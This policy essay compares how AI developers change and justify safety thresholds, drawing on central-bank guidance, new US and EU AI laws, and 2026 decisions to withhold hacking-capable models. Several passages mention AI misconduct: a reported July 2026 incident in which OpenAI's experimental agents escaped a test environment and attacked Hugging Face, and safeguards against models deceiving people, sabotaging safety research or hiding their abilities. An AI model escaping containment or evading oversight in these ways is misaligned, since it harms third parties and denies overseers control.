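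The Bank of England expected unemployment to take about three years to fall to its threshold, but it took eight months. British employers hired far more people than the Bank had forecast, while output per worker hardly grew. In the United States, unemployment fell partly because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In both countries the unemployment rate improved faster than the economy it was supposed to represent, much as an AI model can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

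The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve both changed their interest rate guidance just before unemployment reached their thresholds. In February 2014 the Bank of England switched to a broader assessment of spare capacity in the economy and said that any rate rises would be gradual. The Federal Reserve dropped its unemployment threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7%, and said that its intentions had not changed.

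Neither bank broke its promise, but both were criticized. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, voted against the American change because he thought the vaguer wording weakened the credibility of the inflation target. Investors in Britain had bet on an earlier rate rise almost from the beginning. After more mixed signals in June 2014, Pat McFadden, a member of parliament, compared the Bank of England to an "unreliable boyfriend". The Bank responded to such criticism by saying that its guidance had made businesses more confident, and it did keep rates low for years.

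METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies, includes estimates of when models will reach higher levels of risk. If a company publishes such an estimate and its models improve much faster than estimated, it should review the threshold immediately, before it knows how the next model will score.

The public also knows about Kocherlakota's objection because the Federal Reserve publishes dissenting votes and the reasons for them. When Anthropic's board approves a looser threshold, outsiders can read the new text but can't tell whether any board member opposed it.

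### Making a change possible but expensive

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a government that can overrule its central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. The best penalty in the model is above zero but not prohibitive. The bank then follows its strict policy in ordinary times and gives way only after an extreme shock.

Suppose an AI company could earn $50 million by loosening a threshold just before a launch, and would lose $500 million by obeying a badly mistaken threshold. If changing the rule costs $100 million in delay and lost trust, the company will obey in the first case and revise in the second. This works only when obeying a mistaken threshold costs more than the company could gain by loosening a sound one. If launching a leading model three months earlier is also worth $500 million, no cost of changing the rule will prevent the opportunistic change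 and still allow the correction, so someone has to review the company's reasons for the change.

The table lists six ways to discourage changes to a threshold. Companies have used most of them at least once, but few have promised to keep using them.

| Device | What the company pays | Use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | It must show that a condition it named beforehand has occurred | OpenAI has one for rivals that lack comparable safeguards; Anthropic had a similar one until February 2026 |
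| Notice period | It must wait before using the new rule | Anthropic's version 2.2 promised to publish changes before they took effect, but set no minimum wait |
| Old rule for models already in training | It gains nothing from the change on its next model | OpenAI judged Astra under its existing framework, without having promised to |
| Redline | Readers can find every edit | Anthropic, for most revisions |
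| Outside approval | It must persuade someone who does not share its interests | Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto over the policy |
| Public log of departures | It must admit each lapse | Anthropic published its lapses after the first year; OpenAI promises to acknowledge adjustments it makes because of a rival |

The Bank of England's escape clause on financial stability is a good model because the Bank gave the decision to a different committee from the one that set interest rates. Under OpenAI's escape clause, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. It could give that decision to an outside evaluator without changing the rest of the clause.

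A notice period makes a company wait between announcing a change to a threshold and applying it. Suppose a company learns 60 days before a planned launch that its model will cross a threshold. Without a notice period, it can loosen the threshold and launch on time. Loosening it would delay the launch by 30 days under a 90-day notice period and by 120 days under a 180-day one. The delay is longest when a launch is close, which is when a change is most suspicious. A company that finds a mistake in a threshold early can correct it with little or no delay.

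A company should have to give notice before it either loosens or tightens a threshold. If only looser rules required notice, a company could always become more careful at once, but one that is short of chips could also tighten a threshold the week before a launch and cite it as the reason for a restriction. There should be an exception for emergencies that lasts perhaps 30 days and requires published evidence of the danger.

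A company knows most about the models it is already training, so those are the models whose thresholds it would most like to choose. It could promise that each model will keep the threshold that was in force when its training began. It would also need to define what counts as the same model. Otherwise, it could slightly adjust an old model, rename it and claim the new threshold. European guidelines quoted by METR treat everything a provider later develops from one large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

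A company that thinks the old threshold is wrong could publish the model's result under both the old and new thresholds, and use the escape clause if it has one.

Giving an outside body a veto over changes to a threshold would make self-serving changes much harder, although the body might be slow or cautious to protect its own reputation. A log of departures from the threshold would take fewer resources but depends on the company to report itself, so it works better if employees can report what the company leaves out. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who make such reports.

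### What companies must publish when they change a framework

Some of these promises have had legal force in California since 1 January 2026. Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk, follow the framework and review it at least once a year. The law does not set the thresholds themselves.

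| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Duty after a change | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Give the EU's AI Office the update within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why the framework changed | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
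| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Closely follows California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

None of these rules makes a company wait before it uses a looser threshold. Under SB 53, a company could change its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later.

The California law requires a company to publish a report with each new model it deploys. The report must list any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use and summarize the company's risk assessments and their results. It doesn't have to explain why the company imposed each restriction. A company that keeps a model entirely in house doesn't have to publish a report on it, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties for use. The company must still send summaries of any assessment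 of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, which keeps them confidential.

SB 53 also bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a company that invents a danger to justify restricting access. But an opportunistic company is more likely to cite a real danger that wasn't the deciding reason for the restriction. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

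The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not one that a human hacker carries out with the model's help. The danger of hackers using the model was a large part of Anthropic's case for withholding Claude Mythos Preview.

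Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalties. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties, and Quek's experiments suggest that a low penalty adds little to a promise's credibility. The protections for employees may matter more. A company may not retaliate against staff responsible for safety risks who tell the Attorney General that they reasonably believe it has broken the law. It must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company and tell them every month what it has done in response.

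The EU's fines are potentially much larger. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover would risk up to €600 million, and the European Commission has been able to impose such fines on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. But the company would be fined for breaking the AI Act, not merely for departing from the voluntary Code. Most large American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. The changelog goes to the AI Office, and the public may see less. In METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, the company promises to publish summaries of its framework only "as necessary".

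New York's law started out quite different from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the final version still differs from California's law in areas including penalties and oversight. Large developers must implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. That office might be able to require a proper list of changes without a new law.

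Illinois has gone further on checking compliance, with an act signed on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties concerning frameworks and audits do not begin until 1 January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

California is also preparing for outside audits of AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one September law sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and another bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029. A software trade association objected that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still being developed. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom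 ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations.

Federal policy could still override these state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

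### A justification is not a list of changes

Zhu argues that California and the EU are wrong to ask companies to justify changes to their frameworks rather than list them. A company can explain at length why it wanted more flexibility without identifying the promises it removed. The EU's changelog comes closer to such a list, but a company can describe "how" its framework changed in one sentence that covers a whole group of commitments.

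When Google removed the "2x" from its threshold for AI research, it said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A regulator might accept that as a reason for the change, but a list of changes would have to include a line such as "Removed the example of a doubling and the 2020–2024 baseline; the threshold is now less specific".

Zhu's data give some support to this argument. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of changes undisclosed, though long accounts did not reveal much more than short ones. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes and did not clearly disclose 86% of them, while OpenAI listed twelve items for 42 changes and did not clearly disclose 57%.

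The California law has not visibly helped so far. Companies did not clearly disclose 60% of material changes in the three revisions Zhu examined from before the law took effect, and 67% in the five from after. These are too few revisions to show whether the law had an effect, and of the companies compared, only Anthropic and Google revised their frameworks in both periods. But the figure should have fallen if the duty to justify changes had made them much easier to see.

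Readers would have to be able to check the list Zhu proposes against the text. Producing such a list seems a modest burden, since Anthropic would have needed 86 lines for version 3.0 of its policy, far fewer words than it published about the revision.

Companies would still decide which changes were material, a term that SB 53 does not define. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but a redline of a complete rewrite can be almost unreadable. Requiring both a list of changes and a redline would work better, because readers could use the list to understand the revision and check it against the redline for omissions.

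Auditors also need the list, or they will treat every threshold that was loosened without disclosure as the proper standard. The AI Office already receives each signatory's updates, so it could compare the versions itself without a new law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute over SB 53 was about what a published rule meant. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI chose that classification as a precaution, since it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*.

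The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had then skipped some of the safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that these safeguards concerned misalignment and are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The complaint did not allege that OpenAI had released the model without any protection. Fortune (2026) quotes the company listing safety training, automated monitoring and vetted access to advanced capabilities among its measures.

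OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

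The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading is plausible as safety policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. Punishing a company that applied a label out of caution may also make it slower to apply the label next time. But OpenAI published its clarification with the model, when it already knew which reading would permit the release. If OpenAI had published the same sentence a month earlier, outsiders could have judged the rule before anyone had a product to defend.

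Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there had been no public ruling or penalty, so neither side's reading had been confirmed. The latest known version of the framework was still version 2, which contains the disputed wording.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation of SB 53 "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework on the day of the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. A mandatory notice period before changes take effect would have ruled out a same-day amendment.

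The state has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, did not follow its internal policies, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If these allegations are true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power has had trouble learning whether an AI company followed its own rules.

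SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It had opposed an earlier California bill and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The article also reports a Business Insider journalist's cynical interpretation that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for slowing them down. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the proposal would cover a real gap in the law.

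### Why companies cannot simply agree on a threshold

A company is less tempted to loosen a threshold if its rivals have the same one. Leading developers could adopt a common threshold and promise not to change it separately, but US antitrust law may prohibit this. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold products from customers may be one.

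A sincere concern for safety is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Companies may sometimes develop safety standards together, but courts are wary of standards that shut out a rival. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic competitor. An AI threshold could also shut out a rival if the leading companies set it at a level that their own models had already been cleared to exceed and a newcomer's had not. A joint threshold could also let companies that were short of chips restrict access at the same time,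 without losing customers to each other.

Each company can lawfully publish its own threshold, and others may copy it if they decide to independently. Announcing that it will restrict its models once competitors do the same is legally riskier for a company, because a court might see this as an invitation to collude rather than an ordinary safety policy.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement on their own, but the prospect of such lawsuits may discourage companies from discussing thresholds at all.

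Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify what companies may discuss, such as test methods and evidence of danger, and what each company should decide alone, such as release dates and which customers get access.

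A threshold set by law would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same statute do not need an agreement with each other. A company also could not loosen it on its own. OpenAI has called for national safety requirements that are "mandatory" and "capability-based", according to Xinhua. But legislators would have to update the threshold as models and tests changed, and they usually move more slowly than central banks or AI companies.

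## Whole models withheld in 2026, compared with the published criteria

Three leading AI developers each held back a new flagship model in 2026 because of worries about hacking: Anthropic in April, OpenAI in June and Google in September. All three already had a safety framework, so outsiders could ask of each restriction whether the developer had published a criterion beforehand, whether the model met it, who had checked, what would end the restriction, and what the developer lost or gained by it.

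### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing. The company gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity.

In the system card, Anthropic attributes its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "largely" to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy gave Anthropic no reason to withhold the model, because the company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. Someone who had read only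 the policy and those conclusions would have expected Anthropic to put the model on sale.

Anthropic deserves credit for the footnote, because it could have let readers assume it was following its policy. But the footnote also confirms that outsiders had no published criterion to compare the decision with.

Anthropic could have written a cyber threshold, as OpenAI and Google had. Its policy mentioned cyber operations until 24 February, when Anthropic removed the references in version 3.0. On the same day, it let staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview, after spending 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal systems. It had never taken that precaution before.

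The timing is probably not as bad as it looks, because Anthropic had little to gain from deleting the references. It still restricted the model, and after the deletion it could no longer cite them to justify the restriction.

Outsiders can instead judge a model by a competitor's criterion. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which comes close to OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's wording is open to interpretation, but Anthropic did not choose it to suit its own plans.

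### How strong the evidence of danger was

In one experiment, Anthropic had its models try to write working attacks for flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed in a newer version. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and on 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards a full attack. The programmer Simon Willison quotes these figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), and also checked a different claim himself.

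Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said the model had found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison searched OpenBSD's public list of patches and found one dated 25 March for a crash caused by malformed network packets. According to the code's history, the surrounding lines were about 27 years old.

So the flaw was real, and OpenBSD's developers had repaired it two weeks before Anthropic announced the model. Willison's check could not show that Mythos Preview had found it without human help. Crashing a server is much less serious than taking it over, but Anthropic also reported takeover attacks, including one that gave a stranger full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system.

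Willison also quotes two maintainers of widely used software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been "slop" until about a month earlier and were now good. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Neither was talking specifically about Mythos Preview. Their experience makes the danger more believable, but it also suggests that other models already posed some of it. If attackers could already use those models, withholding Mythos Preview protected people less than the announcement implied. The gap between two successes and 181 suggests that withholding it still protected them to some degree.

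The later reviews by outside security firms have mostly supported Anthropic, but nobody had them in April.

### Publicity, scarce chips and rivals

Willison thought calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but expected the caution was justified in this case. A decision to withhold a model can be both justified and good publicity, but it is harder to know whether Anthropic would have withheld this one without the publicity.

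Anthropic made claims that software maintainers could refute once they had read its reports. It also offered $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they also introduced some very large customers to the product, but the project still cost more than a press release. A company that only wanted attention would do best with a frightening claim that cost little and that nobody could check.

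Scarce computing power is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Serving some fifty organisations takes far fewer chips than serving the public, and users complained that same month that Anthropic had moved capacity away from its other models, which the company denied. Either a shortage or a sincere fear of hackers would have led Anthropic to limit access to a small group, so the group's size doesn't show which mattered more.

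But a company that is short of chips can ration them in other ways. It can charge a high price, limit each customer's usage or start a waiting list, and still earn money. Withholding the model from nearly every paying customer is an expensive way to save chips. However, customers resent high prices and usage limits, while many people admire a company that gives up sales for safety. A shortage is therefore plausible as a contributing reason but less plausible as the deciding one. Anthropic could have made this much easier to judge by publishing how much capacity it had when it made the decision.

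The list of partners counts against the idea that Anthropic mainly wanted to slow its rivals. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models, and Anthropic gave them access, though only for security work. OpenAI was not a named partner. Willison said it would be great to see OpenAI involved, because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Without knowing how Anthropic chose its partners, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was absent because of risk, rivalry or its own wishes.

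Anthropic also gave up revenue and, by Amodei's estimate, part of its lead over competitors, which matters because companies release new models every few weeks.

### The dispute over the risk discussion

Although the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, it did require the company to explain the risk in certain circumstances. Version 3.0 contained two such duties:

- If Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis.
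- If it determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish the same kind of discussion.

Anthropic published its risk discussion on 7 April, the day it announced the model. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this was probably too late under the first duty and possibly under the second.

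The argument about public deployment is stronger. Anthropic said in its announcement that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The discussion was weeks late if giving them the model was a public deployment, but it may have been on time if only the later release to the 40 other organisations counted. The essay calls that distinction unprincipled because the launch partners' software runs so much of the internet that they were close to the worst possible place to put a model that might misbehave.

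One commenter disagreed, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic never publicly deployed Mythos Preview, so this duty did not require it to discuss the risks. Others replied that Anthropic had quoted the duty in the system card to introduce its discussion of the risks, which suggests that the company thought the duty applied. The first commenter thought Anthropic might have copied the passage from an earlier card or written it when it still planned a general release. The policy did not define "public deployment", so neither side could prove its case.

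Staff began using the model internally on 24 February, so the earliest possible deadline was 25 March. By the essay's count, Anthropic would have missed its deadline if it had determined by 8 March that the model was risky enough. If it decided later, or decided that the model was not risky enough, it complied. Anthropic judged the risk from the model pursuing its own goals to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves unclear whether the increase was significant. The policy also did not specify how soon after internal use began the company had to decide.

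Anthropic changed the wording of this duty on 2 April, five days before the announcement. Version 3.1 compared a model's risks with those of models in an earlier risk report, rather than with those of public models. The essay dismisses the change as irrelevant because any missed deadline had already passed. Still, this is another case of a rule changing while people could still argue about how it applied to a particular model.

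If Anthropic was late, little harm followed, and the essay admits that much of the complaint is nitpicking. Its main concern is that a company that struggles to follow a simple checklist will do worse with harder decisions made under pressure. One commenter accused Anthropic of habitually implying a promise and then relying on its literal wording.

The missing definition matters more for access restrictions than the few weeks do. Anthropic's policy had rules for models used only inside the company and for models it had publicly deployed, but no clear rule for a model shared with vetted partners, which is how developers now often release the models they consider most dangerous. The essay proposes counting any deployment outside Anthropic as public. That definition would have settled the question in advance, and outsiders could have applied it without knowing about the company's deliberations.

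### How wider access came about

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped eventually to let people use "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

Anthropic gave only a partial exit condition. It said what had to improve and what it would do next, but gave no test for the safeguards and no date for a review, so it could have waited two months or two years without contradicting itself.

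Anthropic waited about two months, then in June released the Mythos-level Claude Fable 5 with limits on cybersecurity requests. This sequence fits its stated plan. The limits also fit the stated danger, since Anthropic gave the public most of the new ability and kept back the part it had warned about. They would have done little to relieve a chip shortage, because they downgrade only a small share of requests. But two months is also enough time to add computing capacity, so the release date doesn't show whether Anthropic waited because of the danger or because it lacked chips.

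Mythos Preview itself was still restricted on 1 October, when Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* described it as available only to a small number of trusted organisations.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's orders in June

Anthropic's wider release lasted only a few days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the company to withdraw Fable 5 and a second new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both on 1 July.

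The withdrawal was the government's decision, so it provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's motives. The company may have chosen its scope, however. The Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic took them offline for everybody. It may have had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

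Outsiders could doubt the government's motives as well as a company's. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The dispute doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but a published test would have helped the government rebut that suspicion.

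The administration had only begun to write such rules. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced it was restricting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at Trump's request. The company said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

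OpenAI has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. In August, it wrote that it had assessed Sol at High and not at Critical, so "threshold" in the June statement presumably meant Critical. At the High level, OpenAI's framework allowed the restriction on Sol but did not call for it.

OpenAI also acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and said this uncertainty was one reason for "stronger safeguards and a phased release". To separate the effect of this concern from that of the request, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI would have done without the request. Its remark about the threshold suggests that it would have released the model more widely, because a company looking for a safety excuse would be unlikely to volunteer that its model had stayed below its own limit.

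That makes an opportunistic motive unlikely, but it doesn't show that the restriction was principled. OpenAI was negotiating with officials who had forced its main rival's newest models off the market two weeks earlier. Sam Altman had spoken to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the release two days before the announcement. Almost any company would have agreed to the request, whatever it thought about the risk.

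The restriction probably also cost OpenAI less than it would have in a different month. OpenAI lost sales while access was limited, but so did Anthropic, and customers who wanted the most capable models had fewer alternatives. Cooperating may also have spared OpenAI a compulsory order.

Outsiders still can't compare the request with a standard. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government was not disclosing the framework's details. When officials ask a developer to hold back a model, the developer could partly make up for this by publishing the date and terms of the request and stating what its own framework would have led it to do. OpenAI did some of this when it said where Sol stood against its threshold, and that statement is the main reason outsiders can distinguish the government's decision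 from the company's.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing "frontier capabilities at this level" safely required a phased approach, as Hürriyet Daily News reported.

The defenders received the model through the Fairwind Program, which Google had described four weeks earlier as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). So Google had published one part of the restriction, how some users would get special access, before it announced the model. But Google may well have already known what Argon could do when it described the program, which makes the early announcement weaker evidence.

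Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that the defenders and Google's internal teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Everyone else would have to wait while Google adjusted its safeguards using feedback from early testers. This order makes sense because the first users did not need the unfinished safeguards.

Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next in line for access. This order could reduce misuse, because a company can identify and ban a paying customer more easily than an anonymous one. It could also be seen as a perk for the best customers.

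Google had published its cyber threshold long before it announced Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against that threshold and includes testing by independent outsiders. But the report is dated October, so the public did not have it when Google announced the restriction. Neither Zorz nor Hürriyet Daily News mentions a threshold among the reasons Google gave at the launch.

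The result of that assessment could explain only part of Google's decision. The framework doesn't require Google to give defenders access first or specify how long they should have it before others, so defenders-first access was consistent with either result.

**Evidence of danger.** Google says that Argon can find serious flaws, confirm them and repair them without human help. Its example was a flaw in medical software that hospitals around the world use. The flaw left people's private data exposed, and previous leading models had not found it. Google neither named the software nor said whether anyone had fixed the flaw. The figures on finding flaws came from internal tests.

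Argon tied for first place with 68% on a test of repairing security flaws. Almost four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a broad release of Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. Argon was probably dangerous in the way Google described, but withholding it would have denied attackers less than withholding Mythos Preview did in April.

Google gave no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, and the press reports describe no test that its safeguards had to pass first. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, the company opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Two weeks might be enough to correct some filters, but Google might also have planned both dates in advance to get two rounds of news coverage. It could have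 ruled out the second explanation by publishing what the testers found and what it changed as a result.

Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Waiting even two weeks therefore set that effort back, though only slightly compared with those delays.

During the restriction, Google could publicize Argon's leading scores on several benchmarks while few people could try the model. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) observed that users could test the company's claims only after the wider release. A cautious launch was also politically useful that week, because Google announced the restriction the day after its chief executive signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which technology companies promised to police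 the risks of their own AI.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for this restriction, because Google made two changes that encourage people to use more computing power. It set an introductory price of $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model writes, half of what it planned to charge later. It also raised the maximum length of an answer from 64,000 tokens to a million. Companies sometimes accept a temporary strain to win customers, but a company desperate to save chips would not have made either change.

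### Judging a restriction that no rule required

None of the three companies had published a rule from which outsiders could have predicted who would get these models and when. In April, Anthropic had the weakest published basis for its restriction but probably the best reasons. OpenAI had the clearest thresholds, yet it restricted a model that they would have let it release with safeguards. A restriction can therefore be well founded even if the developer never committed to it, and a detailed framework may have little influence on the decision.

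Without a rule, the most useful evidence comes from people who gain nothing by agreeing with the developer. OpenBSD's repair and the later reviews by security firms show that the flaws were real, whether or not Anthropic was short of chips. The scope of the restrictions is also useful evidence, because Anthropic's June release and Google's separate version for defenders both matched the danger each company had described. A company using safety as a pretext would have no particular reason to be so precise.

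This way of judging has a weakness familiar from research on preregistration. The observer picks the relevant facts after learning which company imposed the restriction and how it turned out. Someone who trusts Anthropic can emphasize the partners' names and the $100 million in credits, while someone who doesn't can emphasize the deleted references to cyber operations and the unpublished figures on computing capacity. Both would be choosing from a record that Anthropic largely wrote. A trigger published before Mythos Preview would have settled in advance which of these facts counted.

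Of the three restrictions, the one on Mythos Preview has the strongest evidence of being principled. The evidence for Argon is weaker, mostly because the restriction was short and the developer gave up little. The restriction on Sol is better evidence about the government than about OpenAI. The table gives the answers for each model.

| | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Gemini 4 Argon (September) |
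|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion published beforehand | None for cyberattacks | Two cyber levels, neither of which requires limited access | A cyber level, but no rule on who gets access |
| Whether the model met it | Nothing to meet, though the model came close to OpenAI's Critical level | High, but not Critical | Google assessed the model against the level in its October report; launch coverage mentions no threshold |
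| Who checked the danger | Anthropic and outside testers, then software maintainers and security firms | OpenAI, then US officials using unpublished standards | Google and outside testers; the US government had early access |
| Exit condition | Better safeguards, with no test or date | A government review, on terms that officials did not publish | Adjusted safeguards, with no launch date |
| What happened next | A similar model with cyber limits went on sale after about two months; Mythos Preview stayed restricted | OpenAI limited only the initial release | General release after 13 days, with safeguards |
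| Cost to the developer | Lost sales, part of a lead of several months, and up to $104 million in credits and donations | Lost sales while access was limited | About two weeks of wider sales |
| Possible gain | Publicity, saved chips and ties with large customers | Good relations with the government; perhaps no compulsory order | Two rounds of publicity and political goodwill |

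## Limits on using Claude Fable 5 to build rival models

Those three restrictions were meant to stop hackers, who do not compete with AI companies. Claude Fable 5 came with a much smaller restriction, and its motive is harder to judge because the people Anthropic described as a risk were also its competitors.

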